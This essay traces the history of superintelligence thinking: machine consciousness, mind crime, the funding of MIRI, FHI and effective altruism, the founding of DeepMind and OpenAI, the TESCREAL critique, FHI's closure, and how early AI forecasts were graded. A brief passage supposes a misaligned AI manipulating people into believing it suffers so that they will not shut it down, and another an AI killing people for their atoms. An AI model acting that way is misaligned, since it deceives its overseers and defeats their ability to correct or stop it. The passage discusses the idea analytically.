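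The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. If so, a chip that copies a neuron's signals but not its metabolism may lack something consciousness depends on, which would undermine an earlier step in the neuron-replacement argument. That argument also has little bearing on language models, which do not reproduce anyone's brain part by part. In 2023 Chalmers put the chance that the language models of the time were conscious at under 10 per cent, though he thought it reasonable to give their successors a 25 per cent or greater chance of being conscious within a decade.

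Goertzel is a panpsychist. He thinks everything, even a rock, has some degree of experience, and that a brain or an AI system organises that experience in a richer way. He therefore avoids the question of when experience begins, and on his view no machine is completely unconscious. But this doesn't make it easier to find out whether a particular machine can suffer, which anyone deciding how to treat it needs to know.

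### Why a dangerous machine need not feel anything

Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence explicitly left open whether such a system would be conscious. His later arguments need only a machine that is good at reaching its goals. Yudkowsky often described such a system as an "optimization process", and his standard example was natural selection, which produced eyes, venom and the malaria parasite without being aware of anything. In January 2026 he repeated that an AI could kill people without hating them, just because it wanted their atoms for something else. "Want" here describes what the machine steers towards.

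Searle disagreed in a 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, writing that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives, and that machines rising up to kill people were therefore not a real danger. The best reply is his own example of Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov even though, by Searle's account, it knew nothing about chess, meant nothing by its moves and did not want to win.

Consciousness could still affect the danger indirectly. People may hesitate to switch off a machine they believe is suffering, so a machine with bad goals would have a reason to encourage that belief, even if it felt nothing.

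### Harm to digital minds

Bostrom and Yudkowsky still considered machine consciousness important. Both worried that a superintelligence might commit atrocities inside its own memory. To predict how people would react to terrible news, its most accurate method might be to simulate a million people in full detail, give them the news, record what they do and delete them. If the simulations were conscious, a million people would have suffered and died. Bostrom called this "mind crime". He had estimated in 2003 that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humanity in a millionth of a second, so the victims might outnumber everyone who has ever lived.

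In December 2008, Yudkowsky proposed a test to keep a machine from running programs that were people. The test had to reject every program that was a person, even if it also rejected some harmless calculations, and the machine would run only programs that passed. A program that adds up receipts would pass, but a detailed model of a shopper's mind would not. Yudkowsky did not know how to write the test for the cases in between. He also wanted the first superintelligence not to be a person itself, because its makers could not undo having created one.

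In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky proposed principles for minds that turn out to be conscious. They held that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, even if one is made of silicon or was built in a factory. They also held that time should count as the mind experiences it, so a minute of pain for an upload running a thousand times faster than a human counts as almost seventeen hours. Bostrom argued separately that two identical brains in the same state have twice as much experience as one. If he was right, deleting a spare copy is not obviously harmless, which is a problem for anyone who thinks a backup fully protects against death.

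In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Bostrom and his colleague Carl Shulman advised AI developers to appoint somebody to represent the interests of their systems, and to store the most advanced ones so that people could revive them later and make amends. They also said that an AI able to give informed consent should not have to work without it. But they warned that consent might not protect it, because a developer could build a mind that agrees to anything and then make millions of copies. Hanson's willing uploads show how that could happen without anybody intending it.

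Bostrom and Shulman had also pointed out in 2021 that some digital minds might get far more happiness than a human from the same resources. Anyone whose only aim is to create as much happiness as possible would then have to give those minds everything. The two suggested a compromise in which people keep perhaps one ten-thousandth of the resources. That might still be more than people could use if future resources are large enough, but the compromise depends on the digital minds, or whoever controls them, honouring it.

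### What replacement would cost

Kurzweil opened the January 2026 debate, according to its organisers, the Human+ AI Project. He again predicted that people would come to treat AI as conscious regardless of proof, which Mindplex's writer found encouraging. An opening speaker said that language models were already conscious, pointing out that more than a million people use them as therapists. That use is good evidence for Kurzweil's prediction but hardly any evidence that the models are conscious. Vita-More argued that consciousness might not be necessary for consideration, and that a system able to express preferences may already deserve some. But developers decide in training which preferences a model expresses, so on her view they would also be deciding what consideration it deserves.

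Researchers and executives remained divided in November 2026. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, who expects a large share of researchers to regard AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, says flatly that AIs do not feel or suffer, and that they must stay that way. The same month, *Is artificial intelligence conscious?* (Sandle, 2026) reported that the philosopher Thomas Nagel had dismissed the idea of conscious chatbots, while Anthropic was introducing safeguards against the abuse of its models. Such safeguards take little effort and do not require anyone to settle the question. A wrong decision about legal rights for AI systems would do much more harm, whether it granted rights to systems that feel nothing or refused them to systems that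 can suffer.

Kurzweil sees merging with machines as part of what humans do. He told Fortune that people themselves put language into machines and that this is "a way of us expanding who we are". The philosopher Susan Schneider warns in the same collection that after enough enhancement "the person who remains may not even be you". If she is right, Kurzweil's programme might kill everyone who took part and replace them with other conscious beings, roughly the kind of successors Minsky meant by "children".

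If Searle was right about programs, uploading would be worse than that. Everyone who uploaded would die and no conscious being would replace them, yet the machines would still report that they felt wonderful. That makes Kurzweil's prediction alarming, because people who judge machines by their conversation could bring about Good's zombie world voluntarily. Moravec could be calm about machines succeeding humans because he was sure that a person was nothing more than a pattern, which a machine could preserve.

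Yudkowsky does not object to silicon minds in themselves, but judging by his example of the machine without boredom, he does not think consciousness alone would make a future worth having. At the January debate he said he had some hope for a different kind of machine mind, a group of a hundred extremely cautious human uploads who would alter one member at a time and check the result before going further. The uploads would start with human values, though without human bodies.

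## How these figures shaped institutions, funding and AI companies, 2000 to 2026

In the 1990s people argued about superintelligence on mailing lists in their spare time, with very little money. After 2000 a few people who had made fortunes in software began paying for institutes, conferences and websites on the subject. Some of them also invested in companies that were trying to build superintelligent machines.

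### The Singularity Institute and its donors

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute (SIAI) on 27 July 2000 with two fellow transhumanists, Brian and Sabine Atkins. Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, supplied much of the early money, and according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute accepted donations from April 2001. The institute, now called MIRI, describes its original goal as accelerating progress towards machines more intelligent than people. The tiny charity planned to build such a machine itself, and the *Timeline of AI safety* records that its stated purpose until 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI.

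The institute's first famous donor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* reports that he put up $100,000 in February 2006 to match other people's gifts, joined its advisory board, and in 2007 provided half of a $400,000 matching fund. Larger donors came later, and the table gives some of the totals in MIRI's *Top Contributors* as of April 2026.

| Donor | Total given | Main origin of the money |
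|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $15.9 million | Facebook |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5.4 million | The cryptocurrency Ethereum |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3.4 million | Mostly Jaan Tallinn's wealth |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1.6 million | Skype and later investments |
| Thiel Foundation | $1.6 million | PayPal and Facebook |
| Alameda Research | $0.1 million | Cryptocurrency trading |

Thiel's foundation gave about a tenth as much as Open Philanthropy, but it gave when hardly anyone else would. Thiel seems to have stopped donating in this area after 2015. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports that he said in a September 2025 lecture that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". In 2006, when Thiel supported it, MIRI still hoped to create a superintelligence, but it now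 campaigns to stop anyone from creating one.

MIRI credits itself with being the first organisation to work on alignment as a technical problem, but says that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". Donors have continued to support it since it turned from research to public campaigning. Its 2025 fundraiser, the first since 2019, raised about $3.4 million, including matched gifts, towards a $6 million target, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*. Further large gifts then roughly tripled its reserves.

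### The Summits and LessWrong

Kurzweil, Thiel and Yudkowsky started the Singularity Summit at Stanford University in May 2006, and the institute held it every year until 2012. Bostrom, Drexler and More spoke at the first one, as did sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. The Summits gave people who had known one another mainly through email a place to meet investors and scientists. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of the AI company DeepMind, spoke in 2010. Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, spoke in 2011 and 2012. Christopher Olah, who later helped found Anthropic, also spoke in 2012.

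Hassabis and Legg had already decided to build a general AI before they went to San Francisco to speak at the conference. They went partly to find money, so their speaking there does not necessarily mean the movement had converted them.

Yudkowsky's blog posts probably recruited more people. He wrote many of them for *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog that began in November 2006. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) lists the blog among the Oxford institute's outreach projects. Hanson, a research associate there, later took over the blog. In 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the first content of LessWrong, a forum where anyone could write. SIAI and the Oxford institute sponsored it, and a software company, Trike Apps, hosted it. Two of the readers it brought in, Luke Muehlhauser and Nate Soares, later ran SIAI. Most of the posts were about reasoning rather than AI, so people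 who came to learn to think more clearly also read the case for worrying about superintelligence.

### A small part of a large gift to Oxford

James Martin, a wealthy author of books on computing, funded the start of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) repeats a favourite story at the institute, in which the university sat Bostrom beside Martin at a dinner and Martin was "blown away", though Bostrom remembers no single turning point. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it went to FHI.

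According to Sandberg's figures, Martin's school gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, less than 2 per cent of the gift. For several years FHI had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom, and they took on work they cared less about to bring in money. Amlin, an insurance company, provided £0.9 million for research on whether insurers were all relying on the same flawed models of catastrophe. Until about 2010, much of FHI's research concerned the ethics of enhancing human beings. AI became a main subject after Bostrom started a book on existential risks in 2009 and the material on AI outgrew its chapter.

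Funding grew after *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. In 2015, FHI researchers received $1.8 million from the first grants of the Future of Life Institute, a charity Tallinn had helped found. Elon Musk largely funded those grants. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about three times FHI's total funding in its first decade.

FHI recruited Sandberg, Drexler and the philosopher Toby Ord early on, and by 2019 it had about forty staff. Many left for more influential jobs. Allan Dafoe's team at FHI became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator, helped set up a similar institute at Cambridge. Ough reports that Paul Christiano and Jan Leike spent time at FHI before helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers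 train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Its inventors wanted AI to do what people intend. The method also made language models pleasant enough to sell, and every major developer adopted it.

### Effective altruism

Ord also connected FHI with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. It was a much larger source of recruits. In 2009 Ord met William MacAskill, a graduate student, in an Oxford graveyard, and they talked for five hours about how much people ought to give away. They founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. Its founding was one of the movement's beginnings.

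Its members often compare options by expected value, which multiplies each possible benefit by its probability. A project with a 1 per cent chance of saving 10,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, more than a project that is certain to save fifty. At first this reasoning favoured cheap treatments for neglected diseases. But on Bostrom's 2003 figures for future lives, a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs any number of bed nets. This led part of the movement to work on AI. Open Philanthropy, which began with conventional charity, made AI a focus in 2016.

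By the same reasoning, an altruist might do more good by getting rich and donating than by working for a charity. MacAskill made this case to Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then a student. Bankman-Fried later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and set up a fund that gave money to AI safety in 2022. FTX collapsed that November, and a court later convicted him of fraud. Ough writes that during the summer before the collapse, every other person in the building FHI shared with the movement seemed to be travelling to and from the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried lived.

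### Did the warnings help to start the AI companies?

The best-known version of this claim comes from a New York Times article based on more than eighty interviews. According to the summary in ABS News Service's reprint, *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), those most afraid of AI "decided they should be the ones to build it". The evidence for this claim varies by company.

DeepMind's connection with the early figures came mostly through Shane Legg. He had worked for Goertzel around 2000, and together they popularised the term AGI. Legg has said that reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* persuaded him that AGI might arrive within decades. In October 2009 he gave a talk called "Machine Super Intelligence" to a group of British transhumanists. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) reports that the talk ended with a slide on a "Halloween Scenario" for that period. Legg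 met Hassabis at University College London in 2009, and they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman the following year. In 2011, when he was already working to build AGI, Legg told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century. He went on to lead DeepMind's work on AGI safety, as TIME reports.

Hassabis, by contrast, was a neuroscientist and former games designer who wanted to understand intelligence and use it to solve other problems, and there is little sign that fear drove him. But he needed an investor who would take his goal seriously. An account republished by SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, describes him on stage in San Francisco in August 2010, hesitating before he said that he wanted to build AGI. He also went to a party at Thiel's house, where, according to The New York Times, he "realized he'd hit pay dirt". Yudkowsky introduced him to Thiel, whose firm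 became DeepMind's first important investor.

Tallinn played a smaller part in funding DeepMind than people often suppose. In a reply to the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, someone who was evidently Tallinn explained that he had missed the first round, invested in the next two and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Tallinn became interested in AI risk by reading Yudkowsky. He has given money to MIRI and helped found research institutes on existential risk. He has also invested in AI companies, partly in the hope of influencing how they treat safety. But an investor with 1 per cent of a company has little power over it, and his money helps it grow whether or not it takes his advice. In 2021 he led the first investment round in Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, and FTX led the second.

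OpenAI is better evidence that warnings led to a company. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote early in 2015 that the book was "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and in May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. Musk and Altman announced OpenAI that December.

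Musk also had a personal quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) begins its history at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, where Page was a guest. Musk has said that the two argued about whether it would matter if machines replaced people, and that Page called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans. Joy and Moravec had disagreed about the same question, but Musk and Page had the money to act on their opinions.

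Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million while it was a non-profit (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). Open Philanthropy added $30 million in 2017 for safety reasons. Musk left in 2018, founded a rival company in 2023 and sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

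In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was well placed to know about OpenAI, but he was also teasing Yudkowsky, who had spent twenty years trying to prevent an AI disaster and regarded OpenAI as a likely cause of one.

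So the Times's summary fits Musk and Legg well and Altman fairly well. It does not fit Hassabis or Thiel, who were more excited than frightened. It also does not fit Yudkowsky, who was more afraid than any of them and had given up his own plan to build a superintelligence.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Large neural networks would probably have been developed without Yudkowsky or Bostrom. The 2012 result that convinced most researchers that these networks were powerful came from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto, which had no connection with SIAI or FHI. Google had begun its own neural network project in 2011, and its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. That work didn't depend on either man. Chipmakers were also improving their products for video game players.

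The early figures' effect on the companies is harder to judge, because each step influenced the next. Without Thiel, Hassabis might have found another investor or given up. Without DeepMind, Google would have had less of a lead, and Musk and Altman less reason to start a rival. Without OpenAI, there would have been no dissatisfied employees to found Anthropic. If these three steps were independent and each had a fifty-fifty chance of happening some other way, a similar set of companies would have had only a one in eight chance of appearing. But the steps were not independent, and other people could have started similar companies for ordinary commercial reasons once neural networks worked. The early figures probably had more effect on who built the most capable systems, how openly they talked about AGI and perhaps how soon they began than on whether anyone built such systems at all.

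They probably made more difference to safety research, since nobody else was paying for it before about 2014. Ough thinks that without FHI, the study of AI governance would still have emerged, but later and with fewer experts. But he also raises the possibility that Bostrom's vivid descriptions of AGI made executives such as Altman more aware of its power. Bostrom told him that it was "too early to tell" whether FHI had been a success.

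### What scholars have found

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, spent part of 2007 among roboticists at Carnegie Mellon, Moravec's university. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he compared popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and de Garis with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Both kinds of text express unhappiness with the present world, expect a perfect one to replace it soon, and promise believers new bodies that will not die. Geraci argued that the popular books also win prestige and public support for robotics. The resemblance to religious apocalypses is close in Moravec's case but weaker in Good's or Bostrom's, since neither could promise that believers would be saved. The resemblance also has no bearing on whether a forecast is correct. A doctor's warning that a patient will die without treatment and live with it follows an old religious pattern too, and it can still be true.

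The political theorist Apolline Taillandier studied the intellectual history of transhumanism through its essays, mailing lists and institutions. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* (2021) traces a change from the Extropians' hopes of limitless growth to the study of catastrophe at Oxford. Her work is evidence against treating transhumanism as a single doctrine. However, texts can't show how far their readers agreed with them.

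In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined the movement's online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk had merged into one community, whose ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For instance, a student might read a forum and take advice from a careers organisation that treats AI as the most important problem. The student might then win a prize judged by people from the same forum and get a job funded by a donor who also reads it, without anyone outside the community having to check the argument.

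This is a fair warning, and Karnofsky's early assumption that experts must have good counterarguments shows that outsiders were not doing the checking either. Physicists also train, fund and review one another, but they can usually test their claims by experiment, while nobody can yet test a claim about superintelligence. The study did not measure how many people had joined for social reasons and how many because they found the arguments convincing.

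In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed about two hundred people who worked, or planned to work, on risks to the long-term future, and asked what had led them to it. They credited friends, student groups and careers advice as well as books and blogs. Open Philanthropy had chosen people it considered promising, so their answers are weak evidence about everyone else in the field, and people don't always remember accurately why they changed their minds.

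### The charge of eugenics and the promise of utopia

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harm AI does to marginalised people, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, made the harshest criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their argument has roughly four steps:

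1. These movements share members, donors and ideas.
2. They descend from twentieth-century eugenics through transhumanism. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading eugenicist and soon afterwards president of Britain's Eugenics Society.
3. They inherited its assumptions, above all that people can be ranked by intelligence and that humanity should be improved.
4. Their promise of utopia through AGI now drives a race that harms people in the present, for example by exploiting workers and concentrating power.

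Gebru and Torres want developers to abandon AGI and build systems with a limited, well-defined purpose, which engineers can test for safety as they would a bridge.

The first step is clearly true of the many people in this history who belonged to the Extropians' list, and the donors overlap too. Some direct evidence supports the third. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures as a possible threat, meaning that less intellectually gifted people might have more children. He thought the process was too slow to matter because genetic engineering would arrive first, but the worry came straight from the eugenicists.

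James Hughes, a sociologist who once ran the World Transhumanist Association, objected that an earlier version of the argument treated a loose set of acquaintances like a conspiracy and ignored left-wing transhumanists such as himself. The writer Ozy Brennan similarly objected in the magazine *Asterisk* that the acronym lumps together people who disagree about most things. Transhumanists also point out that the eugenicists wanted the state to decide who could have children, while More's principles leave that choice to each person. Gebru and Torres answer that private choices can express the same prejudices, and that a society in which parents pay for cleverer children may be cruel to everyone else.

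The fourth step is the weakest as an account of AI risk. Yudkowsky belongs to several of the seven movements and wants to halt AGI, and Gebru and Torres do too, in a way. The theory gives the same explanation for people who build AGI and people who would bomb its data centres, so it can't explain why they disagree. It explains the early years better, when SIAI wanted to hasten the singularity and Thiel funded it. An idea's disreputable origins don't prove it wrong, but they are a good reason to ask whose interests its supporters have overlooked.

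Adam Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics, covered much of the same ground in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argued that billionaires' plans for superintelligence, immortality and cities in space rest on bad science, and that they appeal to the rich because they turn every human problem into a technical one and excuse endless growth. His scientific case is strongest on space. Mars has toxic soil, thin air and no protection from radiation, so it would be a miserable refuge from almost any disaster on Earth. But a person can agree with all of that and still fear superintelligence, because the plans he attacks share supporters but rest on different premises, and each needs its own refutation. He is more convincing about power, since a handful of unelected rich men chose which of these ideas to fund.

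Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that much of its work was of low quality and perhaps harmful. She objected to treating risks such as AI and pandemics separately, because the same institutions and incentives may produce all of them. Factory farming, for example, makes new diseases more likely, and better masks don't change that. FHI's researchers usually answered that a small institute could do little about such causes. But Seth Baum, who directs a think tank on catastrophic risk, thought FHI had backed up its fame with serious research.

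### Bostrom's email and the end of FHI

In 1996, when he was twenty-three, Bostrom joined a discussion on the Extropians' mailing list about offensive ways of speaking. He wrote that he liked uncompromising statements and gave the example "Blacks are more stupid than whites", which he said he thought was true. He added that he did not dislike black people, but that most listeners would take the sentence as hatred, and he wrote out a racial slur to show what they would hear. By his own account, he apologised within a day.

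Torres found the email more than twenty-six years later. Bostrom learned that it was likely to become public and published it himself on 9 January 2023, with an apology that Sandberg posted to Twitter. He wrote that he completely repudiated "this disgusting email" and said it was deeply unfair that unequal schooling, food and health care lead to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive ability. He said he was not an expert on whether genes also contribute to differences between groups. Many readers thought he had not retracted the original claim, and some of FHI's staff disapproved. Torres and others took the email and the apology as evidence that longtermism had grown out of eugenics.

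The email is strong evidence about what Bostrom believed in 1996, but weaker evidence about the whole movement, since one member wrote it. Oxford suspended him and investigated. Ough reports that in August 2023 the university told Bostrom, "We do not consider you to be a racist", and accepted that his apology was sincere.

Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024, and many people assumed that the email was the reason. The order of events makes this doubtful as a full explanation:

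- In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, stopped it from hiring and raising funds.
- In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned. His letter praised Bostrom's ideas but criticised his management and his neglect of relations with the university. To the staff's dismay, the letter reached the faculty.
- In November 2022 FTX collapsed, embarrassing everyone connected with effective altruism.
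- In January 2023 the email became public.
- In late 2023, after the university had cleared Bostrom, the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts.

The freeze began more than two years before the email came out, and FHI had already lost many of its researchers because of it. Much of Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million was never spent. Bostrom says Oxford cited a lack of administrative capacity as its reason for the closure and told him the email had played no part. The university has not contradicted him. Its public statement thanked FHI for an "important contribution to this emerging field" but gave almost no explanation for the closure.

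The causes of the freeze are less certain, though there was clearly friction between FHI and the university. One administrator counted 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the donor and the university had approved it. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed FHI for years, wrote that it constantly suffered for being uncooperative. Staff used the wrong email system and travelled without risk assessments. The faculty valued papers in leading philosophy journals, while FHI increasingly employed non-philosophers who did not write them. FHI had also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more independence, which was badly received.

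The rest is conjecture. Some former staff suspect jealousy, a grudge against effective altruism, or sabotage of their plan to move to the physics department. Nearly all the detailed testimony comes from their side. Sandberg's report blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but he acknowledges that it is not unbiased. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* gave the same cause, but it relied on him. Chris Timpson, who chaired the faculty from 2018, declined to comment to Ough. The email may have made the university less willing to rescue an institute it already found troublesome, but nobody has produced a document that shows this.

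## How the early forecasts and warnings compare with what happened

Bostrom thought it was too early to judge his institute, but the dates for several of the early figures' forecasts have already arrived. The table lists the main forecasts. Words in quotation marks are the forecasters' own, and the rest is paraphrase. Good's sentence is quoted at organism.earth. Moravec's comes second-hand from The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online list.

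| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1962 | Machines able to tackle the hardest problems of science | 1978 | Missed by more than forty years |
| Good | 1965 | More likely than not, "an ultraintelligent machine will be built" | 2000 | Missed |
| Moravec | 1988 | "computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010" | 2010 | Missed |
| Moravec | Mid-1990s | Robots do every job at least as well as people | About 2040 | Open |
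| Moravec | 1999 | Home computers run at 100 million MIPS | Before 2030 | Met by about 2025 |
| Vinge | 1993 | "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" | 2023 | Missed on a strict reading |
| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence arrives, but not before 2005 | 2030 | Open |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Hardware matches a high estimate of the brain's power | 2014 to 2022 | Met in 2018 |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Superintelligence in the first third of the century | About 2033 | Open |
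| Yudkowsky | 1999 | Nanotechnology arrives and probably causes extinction | 2010 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | His institute's AI surpasses people | 2005 to 2020 | Missed |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second | 2020 | Missed |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | "we can expect computers to pass the Turing test" | End of 2029 | Open, though models pass short tests |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Open |

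The forecast dates for a thinking machine that have already passed were all too early. The best systems of December 2026 are not superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, because their abilities are too uneven. Patel said in November that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor".

Two of the misses depend on how the forecasts are read. Vinge wrote of the "means" to create superhuman intelligence, and a lenient judge could say that those means already existed in 2023, in the chips and training methods behind today's models. Moravec may have meant computing power rather than intelligence. In the same book, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to have humanlike power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030.

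The hardware forecasts were more accurate. In 2018 the American supercomputer Summit passed Bostrom's high estimate of about 10¹⁷ operations per second. By 2025 a video game graphics card costing about $2,000 could do roughly the 100 trillion calculations per second that Moravec had thought necessary.

Kurzweil was too optimistic about how quickly computing would get cheaper. He told the radio programme Science Friday that the latest machine on his chart performed 135 billion calculations per second. The chart shows what one dollar buys, so $1,000 would buy about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, about one-seventieth of what he had expected for 2020. He still considered his 2029 forecast "right on that track". He also called the chart an "absolutely straight line", although in 2001 he had said that it curved upwards, and his date of 2045 depends on that curve.

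### Why dates for AI are hard to predict

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, offered a reason why hardware is easier to forecast. They distinguished progress by "grind", meaning steady work and money, from progress by insight. People predict grind fairly well, with cheaper chips as the best example, but nobody knows how to predict an insight. They gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem posed in 1859, because nobody could say when it would be solved. Predicting thinking machines from faster computers therefore works only if AI needs no further insights, and forecasters often left that step out.

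Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala worked from 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. The dates were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 that the study treated as expert predictions, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and so did 13 of the other 33. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

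That conclusion rested on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explained in 2016 that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, but they took it to record whether the forecaster was an expert. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them.

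| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The people trying to build AGI were the most optimistic about how soon it would arrive. They may have known more than others, or optimists may have been more likely to choose the work. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to go into AI research in general, and that early dates are probably more likely to get published.

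The faulty column did not affect the study's test of the popular joke that AI researchers always predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Another joke is that AI is always twenty years away. It fits the forecasts Good made in 1962, which was 16 years ahead, and Moravec made in 1988, which was 22. Kurzweil's date for the Turing test was 24 years away in 2005, but he has not moved it, so it is now three years away.

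### How grading changes the score

Kurzweil made enough predictions for people to calculate a success rate. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes daily life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he graded 108 of his own predictions for 2009 and found 89 "entirely correct" and another 13 essentially correct, together 94 per cent of the total.

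For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers on LessWrong and Reddit to grade them. Nine volunteers rated the statements on a five-point scale, each in a different random order. They judged slightly less than a third true, about a third false, and the rest in between. In a later paper, Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called Kurzweil's record surprisingly good but his own assessment of it very inaccurate.

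Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. Armstrong divided them into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgments. Slashdot gives the result as 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecided, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. Kurzweil therefore scores 12 per cent if only "true" counts, or about 26 per cent if "weakly true" also counts and "undecided" is left out.

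Much of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers' comes from decisions about what to count. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer, commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil*, marked the first part false and the second true, which scores 50 per cent if the parts are counted as two predictions and zero if they are counted as one. Kurzweil also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, and he defended this by counting every processor core as a separate computer.

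Some predictions also look too easy. One was that China would be a powerful economic player, although a commenter pointed out that China could have stagnated as Japan did. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told volunteers to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was. Predictions can also depend on one another. For example, forecasts of faster chips in laptops, phones and supercomputers are almost the same prediction.

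In *Futurist predictions*, Dan Luu graded other futurists strictly, giving the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and finding John Naisbitt too vague to score. Luu's rules differed from Armstrong's, so their figures cannot be used to rank Kaku against Kurzweil, but they suggest that low scores are normal for futurists. Kurzweil's successes were mostly in software, the reverse of Moravec's and Bostrom's. He expected live captions, translation apps and the wide use of neural networks by 2019, all of which arrived, some only just in time. He also expected chips made of carbon nanotubes, which did not arrive.

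The choice of predictions can matter even more than how they are graded. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions sorts forecasts into "falsified" and "open", so it has no category for correct ones.

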